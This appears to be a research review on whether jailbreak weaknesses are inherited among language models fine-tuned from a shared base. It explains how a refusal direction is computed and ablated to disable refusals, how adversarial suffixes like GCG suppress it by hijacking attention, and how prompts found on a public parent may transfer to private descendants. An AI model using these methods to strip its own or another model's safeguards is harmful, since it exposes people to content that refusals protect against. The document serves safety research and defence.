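# Inherited refusal representations and shared jailbreak vulnerability in language models built on one base

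## Base models, their descendants and the claim of inherited weakness

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training one from scratch is expensive, so most developers start from a base model that someone else has trained and published, and train a copy of it a little further for their own purpose. Many of the models in use therefore share a base model with others. According to the claim of inherited weakness, they may also share the internal machinery that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If every copy keeps that machinery nearly unchanged, a method that defeats it in one model may defeat it in the others.

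### How one base model comes to have many descendants

Language models go through two phases of training. The first, pretraining, adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse them.

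Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimization often follows, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, where it earns a reward for answers that pass some test. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, place safety training in post-training. An aligned release is a chat model that its developer has published after this training.

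Fine-tuning is the looser term, and means any further training that starts from existing weights instead of random ones. It covers both a laboratory turning a base model into a chat model and a bank later adapting that chat model to its own paperwork. Any model made by fine-tuning another model is a descendant of it.

The Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected data, then a stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, these three stages took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine, including several attempts at each stage. Most of the computing therefore goes into the base model, which all its descendants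 share.

In the same example, the phases are less distinct than the definitions suggest. The midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so a base model may have been trained on a good deal of chat-like text before its formal chat training begins.

The descendants of the Olmo 3 base are a "Think" model that reasons at length, an "Instruct" model for conversation, and several "RL-Zero" models that go straight from the base to reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) correctly treats these as three lines from the same base. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) adds that the Instruct line starts from the Think line's first fine-tuned checkpoint (a saved state of the weights), so Instruct descends from a partly trained Think model as well as from the base.

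Descendants can have descendants of their own, so it is natural to picture them as a family tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines this tree formally. The root is a pretrained model with no fine-tuning, every other model has exactly one parent whose weights it started from, and models with the same parent are siblings. Real families don't always fit this definition, because some developers average the weights of several models into one, which then has several parents.

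*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped such families among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the eighteen models derived directly from it, only five were fine-tuned, and the rest were quantizations, which store the same weights at lower precision.

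Published counts of models built on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, combine the descendants of different bases, because the family includes many models of different sizes and generations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), reported that Hugging Face now counts more than 170,000 models built on Qwen. An earlier Hugging Face count, in TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, was 151,448, while Alibaba's own figure was more than 300,000.

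Members of a tree share a pretraining run, meaning one training of a base model from start to finish. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) defines a base model as the final checkpoint of one such run. A random seed sets the run's initial weights and the order of its training data. Changing the seed while keeping the same data produces a different base model, so two models can have the same training data without belonging to the same tree.

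### Activations, directions and cosine

Claiming that two models refuse "by the same internal means" requires a way to compare their internals. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The network holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding first a contribution from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then one from a small network that works on each token separately. The values in the stream are called activations. They depend on the input, while the model's weights stay fixed once training is over.

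A toy model has two layers and represents each token as two numbers. A token enters as (1, 2). The first layer adds (2, 0) and the second adds (0, 2), so the token leaves as (3, 4). Fine-tuning then changes the model's weights slightly. For the same token, the first layer now adds (3, 0) and the second adds (0, 1), so the token leaves as (4, 3).

How similar are the two results? The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

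cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is their dot product, 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, divided by the product of their lengths, 5×5 = 25. The result is 0.96, so the two vectors point in almost the same direction. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular, like (3, 4) and (4, −3). Length doesn't affect the cosine, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 even though the second vector is twice as long.

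Real vectors have many more entries. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studies Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model that uses 1,152 numbers per token. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. This is only a rough guide because activations are not random, but it suggests that a cosine of 0.4 may be well above chance, even though the two directions are still far from identical.

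Cosine similarity is suited to comparing a parent's vectors with its descendant's because the descendant starts from the parent's weights and so begins with the same axes. Models from different pretraining runs don't share axes, and their vectors may not have the same number of entries, so comparing them requires other methods.

Many researchers think that models represent concepts, such as Python programming, as directions in activation space, called features. To find features, researchers commonly train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, is also thought to represent a concept.

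### Two kinds of inheritance

The literature uses "inherit" for two different relationships. In the first, a chat model inherits from its base model. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) studies this case by comparing base models with the chat models their developers made from them. In the second, a company fine-tunes an aligned release for medicine, coding or customer service, and the specialised version inherits from that release.

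Models that have only been pretrained are easy to confuse with models that have also been aligned or instruction-tuned, because "base" and "pretrained" are used for both. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ask whether fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their "pretrained" sources, but their formal set-up specifies a source that is already aligned. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* calls Gemma 3 1B IT its base model, although "IT" stands for instruction-tuned. Hugging Face's "base_model" label refers to whatever model the developer started from.

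An aligned release already refuses, so its descendants will refuse in the same way if fine-tuning leaves the existing mechanism alone. A base model has had no refusal training. It can pass on only features that refusal might be built from, perhaps one for harmful content or one for declining to do things, and each developer's safety training has to turn these into refusal. Two chat models that separate teams built from one base will therefore share a refusal mechanism only if both rounds of safety training did this in the same way, which is a much stronger assumption.

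If a weakness passes from an aligned release to its specialised versions, it might have originated in pretraining or in the release's safety training. An experiment that begins with the aligned release is not enough on its own to determine which.

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examined 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family and found that the Instruct release, not the base, had the most family connections. This hints that developers more often build on an aligned release than on the base, so inheritance from an aligned release is probably the case that matters for many of them.

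### Two kinds of exploit

Here, an exploit is anything that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some exploits alter the model itself. Someone who has the weights can disable the model's refusals by changing its activations while it runs or by permanently changing the weights. Arditi and colleagues describe their version as a white-box jailbreak, meaning that the attacker can see and change everything inside the model.

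A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Common types wrap the request in role-play, append text found by automated search, or translate the request into a language with little training data. Sending one requires only ordinary user access.

An edit that carries over between related models has different implications from a prompt that does. If an edit worked out on model A also disables refusal in its relative B, that is good evidence that A and B refuse by the same internal means. The edit's transfer is of little use to an attacker, however, because anyone able to edit B already has B's weights and could have worked out the edit on B directly. A prompt that succeeds on both models is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because prompts can succeed for many reasons, but it poses a much greater practical danger.

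Tan and colleagues consider an attacker who has full access to a published model and knows that a company's private model descends from it. The attacker does not know the company's data or training method, and cannot query the private model while preparing the attack. They call this lack of query access "no-box" access, as opposed to "black-box" access, where an attacker can send queries and read the answers. The attacker therefore prepares prompts using only the public parent. If those prompts also work on the private model, keeping its weights secret has not protected it against them.

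### The claim as a chain of four links

The claim of inherited weakness comes down to this:

1. Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's features intact.
2. Descendants therefore refuse by the same internal means.
3. An exploit found on one model acts on those means.
4. It therefore works on the others.

Tan and colleagues make a similar argument. They hypothesise that jailbreak transfer depends on features from pretraining, drawing on earlier work on how closely fine-tuned models resemble their parents internally and on the activation patterns associated with jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues propose a more general hypothesis. If a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input, other models that represent inputs similarly should share the flaw. Shared ancestry would be one of several possible reasons for the similarity.

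Each link can fail separately, and the first is already in dispute. Galichin and colleagues defend it, arguing that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active without forming new ones, which they call feature drift. They also cite competing work that looks for features created by fine-tuning, including some related to apologies and refusals. Even if a model keeps most of its features, its refusals could depend on the few that changed.

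Even if every feature of the base model survives in its descendants, they do not necessarily use the same features for refusal. Feature drift is itself a change in how a model uses its features, so two teams with different safety data could produce models that use different features to refuse, particularly if both teams started from a base model with no refusal training.

The third link is fairly safe to assume for edits, because attackers deliberately aim them at the refusal machinery. It is less certain for prompts. One explanation for jailbreaks in rare languages or odd encodings is that safety training never covered such inputs, so the learned refusal does not extend to them. If so, whether a related model shares the weakness depends on what its own developers trained it on.

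The fourth link can fail even when the other three hold. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, so two models can have the same refusal direction but differ in how strongly a harmful request activates it. A prompt that barely suppresses refusal in the parent may then fail to suppress it in the descendant. To measure this link, Tan and colleagues define a transfer success rate, the share of all attack prompts that succeed on both the source model, where the attacker found them, and the target. If 50 of 100 prompts work on the source and 40 of those also work on the target, the rate is 40%, not 80%. A low rate can therefore result from a weak attack on the source as well as from poor transfer.

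Models built on one base can also share a vulnerability that they did not inherit from it. Developers often use the same public safety datasets, and the resulting gaps in safety training might make even unrelated models fail on the same prompts. A high jailbreak success rate among descendants is therefore not enough to establish inheritance. Researchers also need to test the same prompts on models from a different pretraining run, preferably ones given the same safety training.

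## The refusal direction: how it is found, removed and added

The usual starting point for comparing the internal means by which related models refuse is a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, which covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the residual stream that appeared to control refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

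### Finding the direction

The method starts with two sets of 128 instructions, one harmful and one harmless. The researchers ran every instruction through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer, at the last few tokens of the prompt. These tokens belong to the template that chat software wraps around each message, and they mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its answer, so this is a sensible place to look for what determines whether it refuses.

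At each layer and token position, they averaged the activations for the harmful instructions (μ) and for the harmless ones (ν), and subtracted:

r = μ − ν

This is called the difference in means. Any two instructions differ in topic, length and wording, but averaging should cancel most of these differences, leaving what generally separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The length of r is the distance between the two averages, and its direction, r̂, is r divided by that length.

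However, the harmful instructions are both harmful and refused, so the direction r obtained by subtraction could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their "refusal direction" might represent something like harm or danger instead.

The procedure yields one candidate for every combination of layer and token position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five closing tokens, so there are 160 candidates. The researchers tested each one on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They picked the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal of the harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding it had to cause refusal of harmless instructions, removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

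The last condition matters because many refusals begin with "I cannot", and a direction near the end of the network might represent only the word "I". Removing that direction would block the wording of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. As a further check, the researchers asked an edited Llama-3 8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence, and it could still do so.

The selected layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. If the procedure selects different layers in a parent and its descendant, the cosine similarity between the two directions reflects both any change in the mechanism and the change in where it was measured. A fair comparison uses the same layer and token position in both models.

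### Removing and adding it

Directional ablation takes an activation h and removes its component along r̂:

h' = h − (h·r̂)r̂

Suppose an activation is h = (3, 1, 2) and the refusal direction is the unit vector r̂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The dot product h·r̂ is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, which is the activation's component along r̂. Multiplying r̂ by 2.2 gives (0, 1.32, 1.76), and subtracting that from h leaves h' = (3, −0.32, 0.24). The dot product of h' with r̂ is zero, so h' has no component along r̂, and the part of h perpendicular to r̂ is unchanged.

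Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, because otherwise a later layer could add the direction back. The same operation can be built permanently into the weights, with mathematically identical results.

Adding the direction is simpler. The researchers added r to every token, only at the layer it came from, and the residual stream carried it to later layers. If r in the example had length 2, it would be (0, 1.2, 1.6), and adding it to h would give (3, 2.2, 3.6). The component along r̂ would rise from 2.2 to 4.2.

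Subtracting r also suppresses refusal, but it disturbs the model's ordinary behavior more than ablation does. The activation for a harmless request already has little of the direction, so subtraction pushes it to a value the model rarely produces, whereas ablation sets the component to zero. On Llama-3 8B, both methods suppressed refusal equally well, but ablation raised the model's prediction error on its own ordinary answers from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441.

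In the main test, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests. The refusal score is the share of answers containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the safety score is the share that Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier judged safe. They used both because a model can apologise and then help anyway, or give a useless answer without apologising. On Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. In the opposite test, adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga and said that yoga could be dangerous.

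The edit lowered scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests by less than one percentage point on average, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some of its questions touch on topics that chat models treat with caution.

One result from the same work suggests that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction alone. On a different set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B with its refusal direction removed complied with 79.9% when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). With its default system prompt, which tells it to be safe, it complied with only 22.6%. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Llama-2 can therefore still refuse without its refusal direction if its instructions push it to. Qwen 7B complied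 with more than 70% with or without a system prompt, even when the researchers gave it Llama-2's.

### Removing another model's direction

The claim of inherited weakness depends on what happens when someone finds a refusal direction in one model and removes it from another. Simple algebra gives a first estimate of the effect.

Suppose that the second model's refusal signal is a vector of size s along its own refusal direction, s r̂. The attacker instead removes d, a direction of length 1 taken from the first model, which has cosine c with r̂. The signal's component along d is sc, so ablation leaves

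s r̂ − sc d

The part of this that still lies along r̂ is

s − sc(d·r̂) = s(1 − c²)

The share of the refusal signal that remains is therefore 1 − c², which is 10% at a cosine of 0.947, 75% at 0.5, and 98% at 0.155. The cosine of 0.155 comes from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which compared a direction in the Olmo 3 base model with the refusal direction of its chat version.

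Cosines are misleading here because the fraction of the signal removed is the square of the cosine. When two directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing one takes away only a quarter of the signal along the other. Removing half requires a cosine of about 0.71.

The formula makes the strong assumption that an activation contains only the refusal signal. A real activation contains much more, and some of that may lie along d. For the earlier example h = (3, 1, 2), the formula predicts that removing d = (0, 0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.8 with r̂, will leave 36% of the original 2.2 units along r̂, or 0.79. The actual result is (3, 1, 0), which has only 0.6 units along r̂, because the part of h unrelated to refusal also had a component along d. In other cases, the formula could predict too little instead of too much.

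The calculation also describes a single layer. Repeating the ablation at every layer would not change the answer if each layer kept adding the same thing, but later layers compute their contributions from the altered stream. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of perpendicular directions that each control refusal in the same model. With c = 0, removing one should leave 100% of the other, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. A low cosine between two models' refusal directions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than 1 − c² suggests.

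The share of signal left also isn't the same as the share of refusals left. If a model refuses whenever the signal passes some threshold, it might never refuse with 10% of the signal left, and might refuse nearly as often as before with 75% left. The formula is best used for ranking cases. For example, an edit from a close relative with a cosine near 0.95 should reduce refusals far more than one with a cosine of 0.5.

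Finally, the formula assumes that refusal has only one dimension.

### Is there only one direction?

The perpendicular pairs are already a problem for that assumption. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation, instead of a difference of averages, to find directions that meet criteria like those of the 2024 work. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found "cones", which are sets of perpendicular directions together with every positive mixture of them, all of which control refusal. The cones had up to five dimensions, although their weakest members became less effective as dimensions were added, especially in smaller models.

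Members of a cone can still interfere with each other, so the researchers tested independence more strictly. Two directions pass if removing one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, and removing each one alone produced more harmful answers than removing a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

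These directions seem to contribute separately to the same decision, which would explain how the 2024 experiments could succeed by removing only one. If the directions were backups for one another, removing one should have had little effect.

Optimisation might find directions that change refusal when manipulated but that the model never uses itself. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answered this concern by showing that input text alone can suppress one of the independent directions. A stronger concern is that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, generated using the difference-in-means direction. They accept that this may have limited how distinct the resulting directions could be.

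Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also used the difference in means, but computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal or non-compliance. Some categories concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others cover requests that are incomplete, that need abilities the model lacks, or that treat it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were closer to one another than to the rest.

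Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma, all 11 pushed refusal above 90% on both harmful and benign requests. That alone is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because any interventions will look alike once the model refuses almost everything. However, the researchers also tried weaker settings, and the directions still showed the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. The refusals differed in style. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

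Removing directions gave less uniform results. On a pooled set of harmful requests, removing one category's direction from Llama 3 8B reversed between 14% and 39% of refusals. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70% of refusals in that model, 81% in Gemma and 87% in Qwen 7B.

The 1 − c² formula helps explain the gap. If all 11 directions had equal lengths and a cosine of 0.5 with one another, removing any one would leave 75% of the signal along each of the others. Their average would have a higher cosine with each direction, about 0.74, because averaging keeps what the categories share and shrinks what is specific to each. Removing the average would therefore leave only 45% of the signal along each direction.

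The low figures for single categories need some caution. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the general safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse and left 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories in place. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where removing the same direction reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. The evidence for a shared component is stronger. When Joad and colleagues decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders, they found a small core of features that recurred across categories and a long tail of features specific to a subject or style.

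### Harmfulness and refusal

The difference in means still leaves it unclear whether r represents the harmfulness of a request or the model's refusal of it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by examining harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

The model represented harmful requests that it went on to accept much like other harmful requests at the last token of the user's instruction, but much like other accepted requests at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the first of these positions and a refusal direction at the second. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a defence that couples the two directions, uses the same positions.

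Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to switch the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

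In the forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that what they call refusal may be shallow, and that the direction may mainly trigger negative words whose meaning depends on the context. This weakens the test somewhat, because if the refusal direction promotes the word "No", it would produce that answer whatever the model's judgement of harm. The harmfulness direction's effect is more informative because it pushes the answer the other way.

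That effect has only partly been replicated. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test in 2026 and found that adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% at first but none in a stricter version of the test.

The 2024 directions may mix harmfulness with refusal. For Llama-3 8B, the selection procedure chose the first token after the instruction, next to the position where Zhao and colleagues look for harmfulness. For most of the other models it chose the last token, where refusal should dominate. Two descendants could therefore share a direction because they represent harm the same way, even if their safety training connected harm to refusal differently.

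### Recent and reasoning models

The 13 models studied in 2024 all answered directly, without first writing out a chain of thought. Reasoning models write one before answering, so their refusals may depend on that text as well as on their activations at the end of the prompt.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They steered the model away from refusal by subtracting the direction, and varied what happened to the chain of thought:

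| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written afresh while steered | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered model | 48% |

Removing the original reasoning raised compliance from 39% to 70%, so that reasoning supports refusal. The last row shows that a compliant chain of thought can preserve much of the effect after the steering stops. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal in this model depends partly on the activations and partly on the text, which makes it more resistant to edits of the activations alone.

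The second conclusion needs qualifying. Keeping the original reasoning fixed is a useful experiment, but someone who edits a model and then runs it would let it write new reasoning. When the model did so, the edit succeeded 94% of the time, about as well as in ordinary chat models. The chain of thought is part of how this model refuses, but it offers little protection when the edit can also change the reasoning.

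The reasoning text also strongly affects whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, refuses a request. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument for refusing, it refused all seven benign requests. An argument for complying reversed six of ten refusals, and five of ten in a repeat. The samples are tiny, and the tests covered only the effect of the text, so they don't show whether removing one direction would disable refusal in this model.

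The separation of harmfulness from refusal seems to extend to reasoning models. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found separate directions for perceived harmfulness and for compliance in s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on a Qwen2.5 chat model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the harmfulness direction taken at the instruction had a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction taken at a later position. When Reblitz-Richardson took both directions at the instruction, the cosine was 0.977 after standardisation, largely because both were computed from similar sets of prompts. A cosine between harmfulness and refusal directions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the positions at which they were taken.

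In the original 2024 account, ablating the refusal direction removed refusal with little effect on other abilities, but this does not hold in every model. Among recent models that answer directly, Olmo 3 7B fits the account. Ablation cut its refusals from 25% to zero and barely affected its ability to judge moral scenarios, though its low initial refusal rate makes this an easy test. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablation also lowered accuracy on the moral judgements from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

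In many open chat models, someone with access to the weights can compute one direction from a few hundred prompts and disable most refusals of harmful requests by removing it. But refusal involves more than this direction. Other directions also control it, different kinds of refusal combine shared and separate features, and in at least one reasoning model the chain of thought also helps sustain refusals.

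For related models, a high cosine similarity between refusal directions is easier to interpret than a low one. If the difference in means gives nearly the same direction in a parent and its descendant, at the same layer and position, an edit from one should work on the other. If the directions differ, the models may refuse by different means, or the method may have found different parts of a larger mechanism they share. Telling these apart requires removing one model's direction from the other and counting the remaining refusals.

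## How jailbreak prompts act on the refusal mechanism

Directional ablation requires access to a model's internals, and most attackers can only write prompts. A prompt can't remove the refusal direction from the network, but it determines the activations, so it might keep activation along that direction as low as it is for a harmless request. If successful jailbreak prompts generally work this way, they act on the same direction in a parent model and in any model that inherits it. The evidence that prompts work this way is good for one kind of attack and mixed for the rest.

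### Adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a short string, usually gibberish, that an automated search produces and an attacker appends to a harmful request. Most research on suffixes uses a search algorithm called GCG. Suffixes are convenient to study because the request stays the same, so researchers can compare the model's activations with and without the suffix.

Arditi and colleagues measured how one adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran each of 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction was high for the instructions alone and stayed high with random text. With the suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

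To find out why, they examined the eight attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but when the suffix was present they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped.

These models process text from left to right, so a suffix can't change the activations at earlier tokens or what they encode about the request. It can only affect how much of that information reaches the end of the prompt.

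Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that one suffix on one small model is thin evidence. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. For about 1,000 successful attacks, they then blocked attention from the suffix to particular groups of later tokens. Blocking it to the template tokens that close the prompt made nearly every attack fail, while blocking it to the answer tokens only occasionally did so.

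Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse on 300 failed attacks. At the template tokens, they replaced the attention layers' output with that from a successful attack on the same instruction, and most of the failures became successes. Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction at these same tokens, so suffixes seem to act where the direction is usually measured. However, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix dominated the attention output, not how much activation along the refusal direction fell.

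### What predicts whether a suffix works

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured the fall in Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. For each model, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 request-suffix pairs.

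Let a be the activation for the plain request, b the activation once the suffix is attached, and r̂ the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The three properties they tested are, up to a scale factor:

- refusal connectivity, a·r̂, which is how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction;
- suffix push, a·r̂ − b·r̂, which is how far the suffix lowers that activation;
- orthogonal shift, the length of the part of b − a that is perpendicular to r̂.

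For example, take the activation (3, 1, 2) and the direction r̂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) used earlier, and suppose a suffix changes the activation to (4, 1, 0). The connectivity is the original component along r̂, 2.2. The suffix reduces this component to 0.6, so the push is 1.6. The orthogonal shift is the length of the rest of the change, about 1.56.

When the researchers put all three properties into one regression, push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna. With the other properties at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of a successful jailbreak by about 21 in Qwen, 32 in Vicuna, 37 in Llama 2 and 3 in Llama 3.2. Orthogonal shift had much smaller effects, and more of it was associated with success in Qwen and Llama 3.2 but with failure in Vicuna and Llama 2.

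Connectivity is harder to interpret. On its own, it predicted success only in Vicuna, where requests that strongly activated the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak. In the joint regression, it predicted success in every model except Llama 3.2. The definition of push may explain the difference. Push is the starting level of the refusal signal minus its final level, so among pairs with the same push, a request that starts higher also ends higher. Connectivity would therefore predict success in the joint regression if success depends mainly on how much refusal signal remains after the suffix is added.

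Ablation experiments show that lowering the refusal signal is enough to produce compliance, so push is unlikely to be only a symptom of a successful jailbreak. The regression alone can't rule that out, because a model about to comply might show a low refusal signal at the last token whatever the cause.

The similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that the three properties also predicted whether suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen, a model from a different developer. Too few suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 for the regression to detect an effect.

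### Do other jailbreaks use the same mechanism?

Most jailbreak prompts are readable text, such as role-play, demands for a certain style, or requests split into pieces. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) tested whether these prompts have anything in common with one another and with suffixes. The study used 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven chat models, four of them easy to jailbreak and three much harder.

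For each effective type, they subtracted the model's average activation on the plain requests from its average on the same requests with the jailbreak. The resulting "jailbreak vector" represents how that type of prompt changes the activations. In the four easier models, the vectors had average cosines of 0.49 to 0.66 with one another. Their cosines were markedly lower with two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translation into Italian (which doesn't jailbreak these models).

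They then reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting the vector for one jailbreak type from the model's activations. Averaged over all the types tested, 0% to 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the vector and the model. Even the vector from GCG's gibberish stopped role-play prompts. A random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working, so noise accounts for some of the effect but not most of it. The three models that were harder to jailbreak gave similar results, on 50 or fewer examples each.

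This is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it appears. In three of the four easier models, the jailbreak vectors pointed well away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting any of them would push the model towards refusal, much as adding the refusal direction does. That push could stop a jailbreak even if it had worked by a different mechanism. The intervention also affected more than jailbreaks, lowering Qwen 14B's score on a test of general knowledge by up to 16 percentage points.

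The researchers then removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction. The share of jailbreaks that still worked rose from 2% to 48% in Vicuna 13B and from 0.1% to 30% in Qwen 14B. The harmfulness component therefore accounts for a substantial part of the vectors' ability to stop other jailbreaks, but not all of it. The reduced vectors still stopped more jailbreaks than random ones did, and they remained almost as similar to one another as before, so the jailbreaks share something else too.

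In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues trained probes on nine types of attack and tested them on a tenth. Probes are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Their average accuracy on the unseen type was typically below 70%, and often below chance. The researchers concluded that different attacks exploit different features. But a probe can use anything that distinguishes its training examples, including quirks of the nine attacks, so low accuracy on the tenth doesn't rule out a common effect on refusal.

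### Components that favour refusing and complying

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, traced the effects of seven jailbreak methods to individual components in five Llama and Vicuna models. They measured how far each attention head's output favoured a refusing word such as "Sorry" over a complying word such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B Chat, one head contributed most to refusal and another most to compliance.

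They scaled the results so that the refusal head scores 1 on ordinary harmful requests and the compliance head scores 1 on harmless ones. For Llama 2 7B Chat, they found:

| Prompts | Compliance head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful requests | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 |
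| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |

He et al. conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal components and strengthen the compliance components. This is true of DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon, but it doesn't fit the other results well. GPTFuzz and AutoDAN barely affect the compliance head, and GCG and PAIR succeed even though they leave the refusal head at full strength.

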